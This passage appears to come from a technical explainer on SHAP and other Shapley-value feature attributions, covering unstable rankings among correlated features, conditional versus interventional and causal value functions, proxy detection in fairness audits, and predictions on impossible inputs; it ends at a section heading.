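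In a linear example, income and the ratio are both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the ratio's sign is flipped so that high values of both are good. Their correlation is then 0.9, and the true score is their plain average. Model A gives income a weight of 0.8 and the ratio 0.2, and model B does the reverse. The two models are equally accurate, and each one's error variance is only about 2% of the true score's variance.

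Under the interventional value function, a feature's credit in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. For an applicant whose features both equal 1, model A therefore gives 0.8 to income and 0.2 to the ratio, and model B gives 0.2 and 0.8. Under the conditional value function, the credits are 0.53 and 0.47 for model A and the reverse for model B. The gap is a tenth as large, but the order still depends on which model the lender happened to get.

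### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They rank features by their overall importance $\varphi_j(f)$ in a model $f$, for example the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ over many cases. One might want such a ranking to be:

- Faithful: it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ in the model it describes.
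- Stable: it is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof needs one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, there must be a model $f$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ and another model $f'$ with $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$. Models A and B above are such a pair. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If it places income above the ratio, a stable ranking must keep that order for model B. But the ratio has the larger importance in model B, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If it places the ratio above income, it is not faithful to model A.

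The argument doesn't use the Shapley formula, so the theorem covers any measure of importance. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that the core result is close to trivial, since no fixed ranking can match two models that rank the features differently. It is harder to determine when models will differ. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each order has probability 1/2, so two training runs give different orders half the time. If one feature has a clearly larger effect, the order can be stable even when the features are highly correlated.

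It is unclear how much larger the effect must be. When the correlation is 0.9 and the two coefficients differ by 0.2, the order still changes 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations but never in another. The theorem also concerns only order, so a swap between credits of 0.53 and 0.47 counts as much as one between 0.8 and 0.2, although only the latter would surprise most users.

### Why boosting favours the feature it picks first

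The size of the gap depends on the kind of model. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose the first tree splits on income. That removes the part of the signal that the ratio shares with income, and the ratio's remaining variance is only $1-\rho^2$ of the original. Later trees therefore have more reason to return to income. In the idealized calculation by Caraker and colleagues, the $T$ trees of a model divide their splits between the leading feature and another feature from its group as

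$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the leading feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other. This factor is about 2 at a correlation of $\rho = 0.7$ and about 5 at $\rho = 0.9$, even if both features matter equally.

The calculation assumes that a split captures all of a feature's signal. A single yes-or-no split on a normally distributed feature captures at most $2/\pi$ of its variance, or about 64%, which lowers the predicted factor to $1/(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\rho^2)$. Caraker and colleagues also counted splits in models they trained on simulated data.

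| Splits on the leading feature relative to another | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Predicted, with the correction | 1.45 | 2.06 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Measured, trees of depth 3 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Measured, trees of depth 6 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Measured, trees of depth 10 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

The fivefold factor never appears. The corrected formula works well for the simplest trees, but deep trees favour the leading feature by a factor of 2.2 even at a correlation of 0.3, so correlation can't be the main cause there. Credit is also only roughly proportional to splits. The formula is most useful for explaining the direction of the effect.

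The mechanism itself has better support. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compared one long sequence of trees with many short, independently trained sequences that had the same total number of trees. Credit became increasingly concentrated on one feature of a correlated group as the single sequence grew, but not in the average over independent models, so training a bigger model makes the concentration worse. At a correlation of 0.9, rankings from repeated runs had an average rank correlation of 0.938 for single models with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for ordinary tuned models and 0.977 for averages over independent models. All three figures are high because the simulated groups differed in importance, so most of the reshuffling happened within groups.

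### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable feature rankings in 52 of them (68%). For each data set, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, changing only the random seed. They computed every feature's average absolute SHAP value on the same 500 cases and examined all pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair's flip rate is the share of the 20 models that rank its two features in the less common order. A data set counted as unstable if at least one of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%.

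One unstable pair is enough for a data set to count as unstable, so data sets with more features have more chances to qualify. The share counted as unstable was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones. Caraker and colleagues consider the 68% figure conservative because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just 10%. But chance can also inflate the figure. By their own power calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a data set with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that some reordering is widespread, but it gives little information about how often the top of a ranking changes.

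In a data set of 569 breast tumours, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order is nearly random, with a flip rate of 48%. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate is only 2%.

In Caraker and colleagues' simulated credit data, where income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.99, the order of the two flipped in 8% of cases. The paper's introduction suggests a larger effect, saying that each can rank first about half the time. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs, because the correlated features there differ clearly in importance. The largest effect came from a simulation that split income into five correlated parts, such as salary and bonus. The top reason for refusal varied between models for 43.2% of the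 6,602 refused applicants, which matters to a lender that has to tell people why it turned them down.

### When the model changes and when the explanation does

Attributions can be correct even when the ranking changes on retraining, because the model has changed too. In this case, model A relies more on income and model B relies more on the ratio, so an attribution that reflects this is correct for each. Caraker and colleagues accept this in their paper on boosting, where they write that a model that uses one feature of a correlated pair has a legitimate attribution that credits that feature alone. A lender with a single model in use can therefore say which feature that model relied on. It would be a mistake to present this as a finding about what makes borrowers default, since an equally good model would have supported a different finding.

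The explanation can also change while the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. Another run on the same network and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history. The lists differ because these versions of SHAP fill in absent features from a small random set of background cases, here 100, and a new set gives new estimates.

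Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources of disagreement by varying either the training seed or the background cases while holding the other fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two small data sets, with 392 and 988 cases, and resampling the background cases caused more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 each. In a similar check on the breast tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found unstable orders for 87% of feature pairs across 20 neural networks, but for only 11% when they reran SHAP on one network with 50 background cases, and 4% with 200. More computation on a single model can reduce sampling error, but it can't show how the ranking would change if the model were retrained.

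This distinction also limits what Caraker and colleagues prove about fairness audits. They consider a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a postcode that tracks race, and a legitimate feature that is correlated with the proxy and about equally important. An auditor who flags the proxy if it outranks the legitimate feature will flag it with probability close to 1/2, and audits of two separately trained models will disagree half the time. With three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, they put the chance of getting all three right at 1/8.

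The coin flip happens in training, though, so an auditor who examines the model a lender uses will get the same order each time, apart from sampling error, and that order describes the model correctly. The result applies to an auditor who wants to use a single model to judge the lender's training procedure or predict how next year's model will behave. The figure of 1/8 also assumes that each pair has a correct order, which interchangeable features don't have. Rank is also a weak test of how much a model relies on a feature. In model A, the ratio ranks second but still has a weight of 0.2.

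### Averaging over models and reporting ties

No ranking can meet all three demands, so Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models independently and averages each feature's importance over them. It reports a tie when the evidence doesn't separate two features, meaning that the average difference in their importance, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. Income and debt-to-income ratio might then be listed as joint main factors. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

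Most of the gain in stability seems to come from simple averaging. The full DASH procedure also varies the training settings and selects models that differ in which features they use, but in the paper on boosting, Caraker and colleagues found that averaging over random seeds gave equally stable rankings. On the breast tumour data, the average rank correlation between runs rose from 0.376 for single tuned models to 0.925 with DASH.

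Ranking two features correctly 95% of the time requires averaging over about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, this is about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair was 29.8% with 25 models and zero with 50. But they had only 50 models to draw from, so the rate was probably zero because every average of 50 used the same models.

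Averaging also changes which model the Shapley values describe. By the additivity axiom, the average of several models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of a model that averages their predictions. If the lender uses model A, an average over A and B gives the two features equal credit, although neither model treats them equally. The equal split is a sensible summary of what the training data support, but it is the wrong explanation for why model A refused an applicant.

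An older proposal, from Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) in *Partial Order in Chaos*, avoids averaging. It considers all models whose error stays below a chosen limit and keeps only the feature comparisons that hold in every one of them. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. In their motivating example, five neural networks learn a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles, and the input to explain has the same value for both. Averaging the networks' SHAP values gives 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, a difference absent from the true function. Four of the five networks rank $x_2$ first, and the exception has the second-lowest error. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked but places both above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above the irrelevant $x_4$.

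Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison in their partial order also holds in the rankings that averaging produces, so the method only removes comparisons and never reverses one. The partial order is sensitive to the error limit, because a looser limit admits more models, and one model that orders two features differently is enough to remove their comparison. Finding all the good models is also hard in general, and the method covers only additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests.

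*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores the stability of explanation methods as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation after a small disturbance such as added noise, a redundant feature or retraining. Measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information scored higher than SHAP. But a method that gave every feature the same credit in every model would get a perfect score of 1, so a high score is only useful alongside evidence that the explanation describes the model.

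### Comparing attributions with the formula behind the data

Simulations can also test explanation methods, because the researcher knows which features matter. For *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino generated two data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features (median absolute correlation about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four types of model (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which trace the average prediction as one feature varies) and permutation importance (which measures the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature).

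They repeated this 500 times and compared the resulting rankings with the true order of the weights for the top ten features. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

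Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the explanation methods obscure what drives a model. Their comparison can't establish that, because it checks the explanations against the weights that generated the data, not against the fitted models. If a boosted model relied on a correlated substitute for an important feature, a correct explanation of that model would score badly. The difference is clearest in linear regression, where an interventional SHAP ranking depends only on the fitted coefficients and the spread of each feature, whatever the correlations. If that ranking doesn't match the true weights, the cause must be the fitted coefficients or the features' scales, not the way SHAP divides the credit.

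The results are evidence against using attributions to learn what drives the outcome, as many people do. They don't show that a correlation of 0.20 is enough to cause the problem, because the same data set also contained a smaller number of much stronger correlations, which may account for most of it.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting the attribution for each group. In the loan example, income and debt-to-income ratio would form one group, and its total would be 1 in both model A and model B. Choosing the groups takes judgement, and Cickovic and Serafino note that it can become a research task of its own when many variables are correlated.

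## A feature the model never reads

Retraining can shift a model's reliance from one correlated feature to another, and in the extreme case the model stops using one of them. Under the conditional value function, the unused feature can still receive as much credit as the one the model uses, even though changing the unused feature's value can't change any prediction.

### Credit without use

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time.

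| Coalition | Conditional worth | Interventional worth |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Feature 2 | $x_2$, which equals $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The two columns differ only in the row for feature 2. Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the output, but plugging $x_2$ into the model while drawing $x_1$ at random reveals nothing. Under the conditional value function, feature 2 adds $x_1 - 1/2$ when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its credit is

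$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1 - x_1) = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

Feature 2's credit is +1/4 if both inputs are 1 and −1/4 if both are 0, the same as feature 1's. Under the interventional value function, feature 2 instead gets 0 and feature 1 gets the full $x_1 - 1/2$.

The misplaced credit can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that returns $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In nearly all cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is close to 2.5. In one rare case, both inputs are 5 and the output is 25. The Shapley values for that case divide the difference of about 22.5 between the two inputs. Because $x = 5$ occurs only when $y = 5$, the output can be predicted from either input alone, so $x$ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

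They saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. Training had set the coefficients of seven of the ten features to zero, but all seven still received credit under conditional Shapley values. Correlation may not be the only reason. The calculation averaged over patients who exactly matched the patient being explained. In a small data set, a single precise measurement can identify one patient, which makes any feature look informative.

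A feature can get credit without being an input. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI as a fifth player in the Shapley calculation, it received conditional credit and the other features received less.

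### Axioms for the game and properties of the model

Giving credit to an unused feature is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Feature 2 in the first example is not such a player, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from 1/2 to 1 when $x_1 = 1$. The axiom applies to the game $v$, regardless of whether the formula for $f$ contains $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi both resolve the apparent contradiction this way. Giving zero to unused features is a separate requirement on the model, and the conditional value function does not meet it.

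The conditional game can also lose other properties of the model, such as monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases, in which $(x, y)$ is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output, but when $x = 1$, the conditional credit of $y$ is about +16 if $y$ is 0 and about −8 if $y$ is 1. This happens because a low $y$ guarantees a high $x$ in these data, and $x$ has a hundred times the effect on the output. A user who compared the two explanations would conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

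They also report that conditional credits violate additivity. In their example, the credit of $y$ in $y^2 + x$ is 13.25, which is not the sum of its credits in $y^2$ and in $x$. This happens because they treat only one feature as a player when explaining $y^2$ or $x$, but both when explaining $y^2 + x$. If both features are players every time, $y$ gets 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to 13.25 as additivity requires.

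The interventional version can still give unequal credit to two features that the model treats identically. Suppose $f = x + y$, where the features are independent, $x$ is 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1, and $y$ is 2 with probability $q$ and otherwise 1. When both are 2, their credits are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, which differ unless $p = q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think the credits should differ even though the model is symmetric, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is above average.

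Shapley's uniqueness theorem can't settle such disagreements, because it takes $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of games makes the theorem "meaningless" as an argument for any one method. They instead state axioms for $f$ and prove that only the baseline version satisfies all those on their list. These include zero credit for unused features and a requirement that raising a feature never lowers its credit if the model's output rises with that feature.

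The analyst must still choose a method and a baseline. If the last requirement is replaced with one that credits be proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, the unique method is Integrated Gradients. It adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, the baseline version of Shapley values gives credits of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the choice of baseline useful flexibility. For a refused loan, for example, the analyst can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change.

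### The case for each value function

Janzing and colleagues treat the choice as a question about what causes the algorithm's output. The inputs cause the output, so one measures the effect of an input by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. A person's income and debts may influence each other, but typing a different income into a model doesn't change the number in the debt field. The absent inputs therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, which gives the interventional value function. Using this function requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world.

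If they are right, the paper that introduced SHAP gave the wrong definition but a correct approximation, and researchers who tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately made SHAP worse. Practice has largely followed their view. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

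In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend the conditional version. They argue that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour, because many formulas give the same output on every real case. If the other features determine a person's sex, an expression in those features can replace sex in the formula. The new model never uses sex, so its interventional credit for sex is zero, but it gives every real person the same output as before.

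They tested a milder version on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The interventional credit of sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits of the two networks stayed similar. Frye and colleagues describe conditional credit as measuring dependence on the information a feature carries, whatever the formula looks like. (They also object that the interventional version evaluates models on impossible inputs.)

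The example of Janzing and colleagues shows that no attribution can satisfy both sides. Suppose credits must add up to the output minus its average, be zero for unused features, and be the same for any two models that agree on every input that can occur. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on every such input. When both features are 1 and their average is 1/2, the first two requirements give $x_1$ a credit of 1/2 in $f$ and 0 in $g$, which violates the third. Interventional Shapley values violate the third requirement, and conditional Shapley values violate the second.

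Chen and colleagues think which version is right depends on whether one wants attributions to be true to the model or true to the data. To illustrate the first purpose, they fitted a logistic regression to Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, though, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is exactly the change from resetting it to its average.

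For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional credit, because a gene that the Lasso dropped could still get conditional credit. But interventional credit from an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So a user who wants to learn about the data may not need the conditional version.

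As the model improves, conditional Shapley values increasingly describe the data rather than the model. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model, the conditional worth of a coalition of features is the probability of the outcome given those features. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional credit in a single forest trained on all ten. Conditional credits show which features predict the outcome, but little about the particular model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper with Shapley attributions state which version it computed.

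### Looking for a proxy

The dispute is sharpest in fairness audits, because lenders and employers often leave a protected attribute out of a model but include close substitutes for it. Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group 1 and half to group 0, and each applicant's postcode is also labelled 1 or 0, matching their group 90% of the time. One model uses only the postcode label as its score, and another uses only the group label. The table gives the credits for an applicant whose group and postcode are both labelled 1.

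| Model | Value function | Credit of group | Credit of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score = postcode | Interventional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score = postcode | Conditional | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score = group | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score = group | Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The postcode model's average score is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. An auditor who sees only the interventional credit of 0 for group would miss this gap. The conditional credit of 0.2 reveals it, and is half of the 0.4 by which group 1's average exceeds the overall average of 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional version this way, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find substitutes.

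The interventional credits show which column each model uses. The conditional credits make this less clear, and if postcode matched group perfectly, all four would be 0.25. A lender could then stop using group membership without changing the explanation. Conditional credits can also mislead an individual applicant. Someone in group 1 with a postcode of 0 gets a score of 0 from the postcode model, with conditional credits of +0.2 for group and −0.7 for postcode. The explanation counts group membership in the applicant's favour, even though group membership had no effect on the score.

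A positive conditional credit also doesn't establish that a model is unfair. If we replace postcode with a record of past repayments that has the same correlation with group, the numbers stay the same, but many people would judge the model differently. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that fairness criteria differ in the sense in which they require a protected attribute to be irrelevant. One sense is that the prediction function doesn't use the attribute. Another, demographic parity, is that predictions are statistically independent of it. The postcode model meets only the first criterion, so the auditor has to decide which one matters before choosing a value function.

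In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) trains a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley values of the model's features. If this classifier does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even when favourable and unfavourable effects cancel out in the final scores. The test works for the postcode model with interventional credits. The postcode's credit is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign predicts the group correctly 90% of the time. However, the test can't distinguish a substitute for group from a legitimate feature that correlates with group.

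### Causal Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues consider interventions on a model's inputs. One can also ask what would happen to the prediction after an intervention on the real features, where changing one may change others. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the worth of a coalition as

$$v(S) = E\big[ f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S) \big]$$

The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values rather than merely observing them. Forcing a barometer to a low reading does not cause rain, although a low reading is normally evidence that rain is coming.

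The main example is again a model that ignores one of its features, $f = \beta x_2$. Both features have mean 0, and the mean of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. Four causal structures can produce this correlation.

| Relation between the features | Example ($X_1$; $X_2$) | Interventional credit of $X_1$ | Conditional credit of $X_1$ | Causal credit of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | Season; temperature | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |
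| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Temperature; season | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
| Both have a common cause | Obesity; sleep apnoea, with a shared genetic cause | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | Obesity; sleep apnoea, with mutual effects | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |

The interventional and conditional versions each give the same answer in every row, because neither uses causal information. The causal version gives the unused feature credit only when changing it would change the feature that the model uses.

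This also helps with the postcode. If group membership influences where people live, group gets a causal credit of 0.2 and postcode gets 0.3 in the postcode model, while group gets 0.5 and postcode gets 0 in the group model. These credits reveal the proxy and distinguish the two models. But the result depends on assuming that group influences postcode. If the two were correlated only through a common cause, group would get no causal credit in the postcode model.

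Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On one day in October 2012 and another in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted about 6,200 rentals. The interventional credits were nearly identical for the two days and went mainly to temperature. The causal credits also reflected the season, so 13 °C counted differently in a month when that is warm for the time of year. Heskes and colleagues argue that the causal credits better match how people explain events, which is by comparing them with what is normal, but they had not yet tested this with users.

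The analyst supplies a partial causal order instead of a complete causal diagram. Here the long-term trend comes first, then season, then weather. For features with no order among them, the analyst must also say whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. Asymmetric Shapley values need only the order, but they don't distinguish these two cases.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

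All the versions so far explain a model's output, but many users want to know what affects the real outcome. A feature's effect on the model's output is reliable evidence of that only under strict conditions. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under four assumptions, changing an input affects the prediction on average if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The assumptions are that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly, no relevant variable is missing, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and the statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure. If a direct cause is missing, a proxy for it can affect the prediction instead.

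Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the model's output $f(X)$ with the real outcome $Y$, so that $v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate them without evaluating every coalition. Suppose ten features form a causal chain that ends in the outcome. Setting a feature stops changes further up the chain from affecting the outcome. A coalition's worth therefore depends only on its member nearest the outcome, so the 1,024 coalitions have at most 11 different worths.

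Their algorithm finds all such groups of equivalent coalitions from the causal diagram and evaluates each group once. In the best case, the number of groups grows linearly with the number of features, and in the worst case, no two coalitions are equivalent. Across 156 data sets, the number of groups was often far below the worst case. If there are too many groups to evaluate, a companion method estimates the Shapley values from as many as the available compute allows.

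Do-Shapley values require a causal diagram that includes the outcome. The effects of the interventions must also be calculable from the available data, which hidden common causes can prevent. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check this second requirement for each feature on its own. Before their result, an analyst could discover halfway through a long calculation that one coalition's worth could not be determined. In their experiments, they learned the diagrams from the data and then treated them as correct. They showed that the calculation is fast and accurate for a given diagram, but did not measure how much the credits change if the diagram is wrong.

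### A feature that only corrects another

Some features deserve no credit for a different reason: the model uses them, but they tell us nothing about the outcome on their own. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has the disease, but it is needed to interpret the reading. With $G = 140$, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate and about 2% after one with 100, because the larger breakfast already explains the high glucose.

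A good model therefore uses $C$, and a large breakfast gets negative conditional credit. Someone who reads the attribution as a list of risk factors would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Statisticians call a feature like $C$ a suppressor. $C$ and $Y$ are associated only when we hold their common effect, $G$, fixed.

Cc-Shapley values (short for "causal context") avoid this by observing the feature of interest but intervening on the others. The contribution of feature $j$ to a coalition $S$ is

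$$E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so learning $C$ adds nothing. But $C$ still helps to interpret an observed glucose reading, and that improvement counts towards $G$'s credit. The table applies the formulas to a patient with $G = 140$ and $C = 100$, using the exact probability of diabetes as the model. The total to explain is the drop in probability from 15% to 2%, or −0.13.

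| Method | Credit of carbohydrates | Credit of glucose | Total (before rounding the credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.39 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| Conditional | −0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Do-Shapley values are zero because changing this patient's breakfast or glucose level would not alter whether they have diabetes. The zeros describe the causes correctly, but they don't show which measurements are informative. Causal Shapley values are still negative for carbohydrates because they explain the model, which does respond to $C$.

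Martin and Haufe found a similar reversal in a simulation where a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. Once the model also had blood sugar measurements, ordinary Shapley values gave high BMI a negative credit, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one. In real data on eight proteins, some credits moved closer to what each protein indicates on its own. The method requires a causal diagram that includes the outcome, and it assumes no hidden common causes. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features, because the method fits new models for each feature and every coalition of the others.

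Cc-Shapley values treat the feature of interest differently from the rest of the coalition, so they don't come from a single game $v$, and the efficiency axiom fails. For the patient in the table, the predicted probability of diabetes is well below average, but the only non-zero credit is positive. Zero is the right credit for breakfast if the question is what indicates diabetes, but a doctor who asks why the model's prediction is so low needs to know about the breakfast.

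## Predictions at inputs that cannot occur

The interventional value function gives no credit to features that a model ignores, but it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal, here assumed to be independent, and the analyst has added their product as a third feature, $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. Every real case satisfies this equation, including those in the training data.

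Suppose we want to explain the prediction for the input (2, 3, 6). For each coalition, the method keeps the present values and takes the absent ones from a randomly drawn case. If that case is (0.5, −1, −0.5), the method runs the model on these inputs:

| Features present | Input to the model | First value times second | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1, −0.5) | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 3, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
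| 3 | (0.5, −1, 6) | −0.5 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 3, −0.5) | 6 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (2, −1, 6) | −2 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.5, 3, 6) | 1.5 | 6 |

None of the six inputs satisfies the equation. Only the empty and full coalitions use real cases.

Training does not constrain what the model outputs at such inputs. The three models below give the same output for every real case, so tests on real data cannot distinguish them. For (2, 3, 6) they all output 6, which is 6 above the average.

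| Model | Interventional credits of features 1, 2, 3 | Conditional credits of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 4 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| $11x_3 - 10x_1x_2$ | −30, −30, 66 | 1, 1, 4 |

The interventional credits describe the formulas correctly. The third model's output rises by 11 when $x_3$ rises by 1 and the other inputs stay fixed, but in real cases $x_3$ can't change on its own. The conditional credits are the same for all three models because they depend only on outputs for real cases. Knowing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing $x_3$, or any two features, brings it to 6.

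Frye and colleagues generalize the argument. If $d$ underlying quantities determine $n$ features, the data satisfy $n - d$ equations. Each equation can be written as an expression that equals zero for every real case, and adding such expressions to a model's inputs changes its formula but none of its real predictions. Infinitely many models therefore make the same predictions on real cases but have different interventional credits. The two census networks from the previous section, only one of which showed interventional credit for sex, are a practical example. They aren't strictly guaranteed to have equal conditional credits, though, because they disagreed on 1.5% of people.

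Frye and colleagues also used their drug-use experiment with retrained forests to check TreeSHAP. The software failed to reproduce the conditional credits, so they conclude that it doesn't provide them.

### How trained models extrapolate

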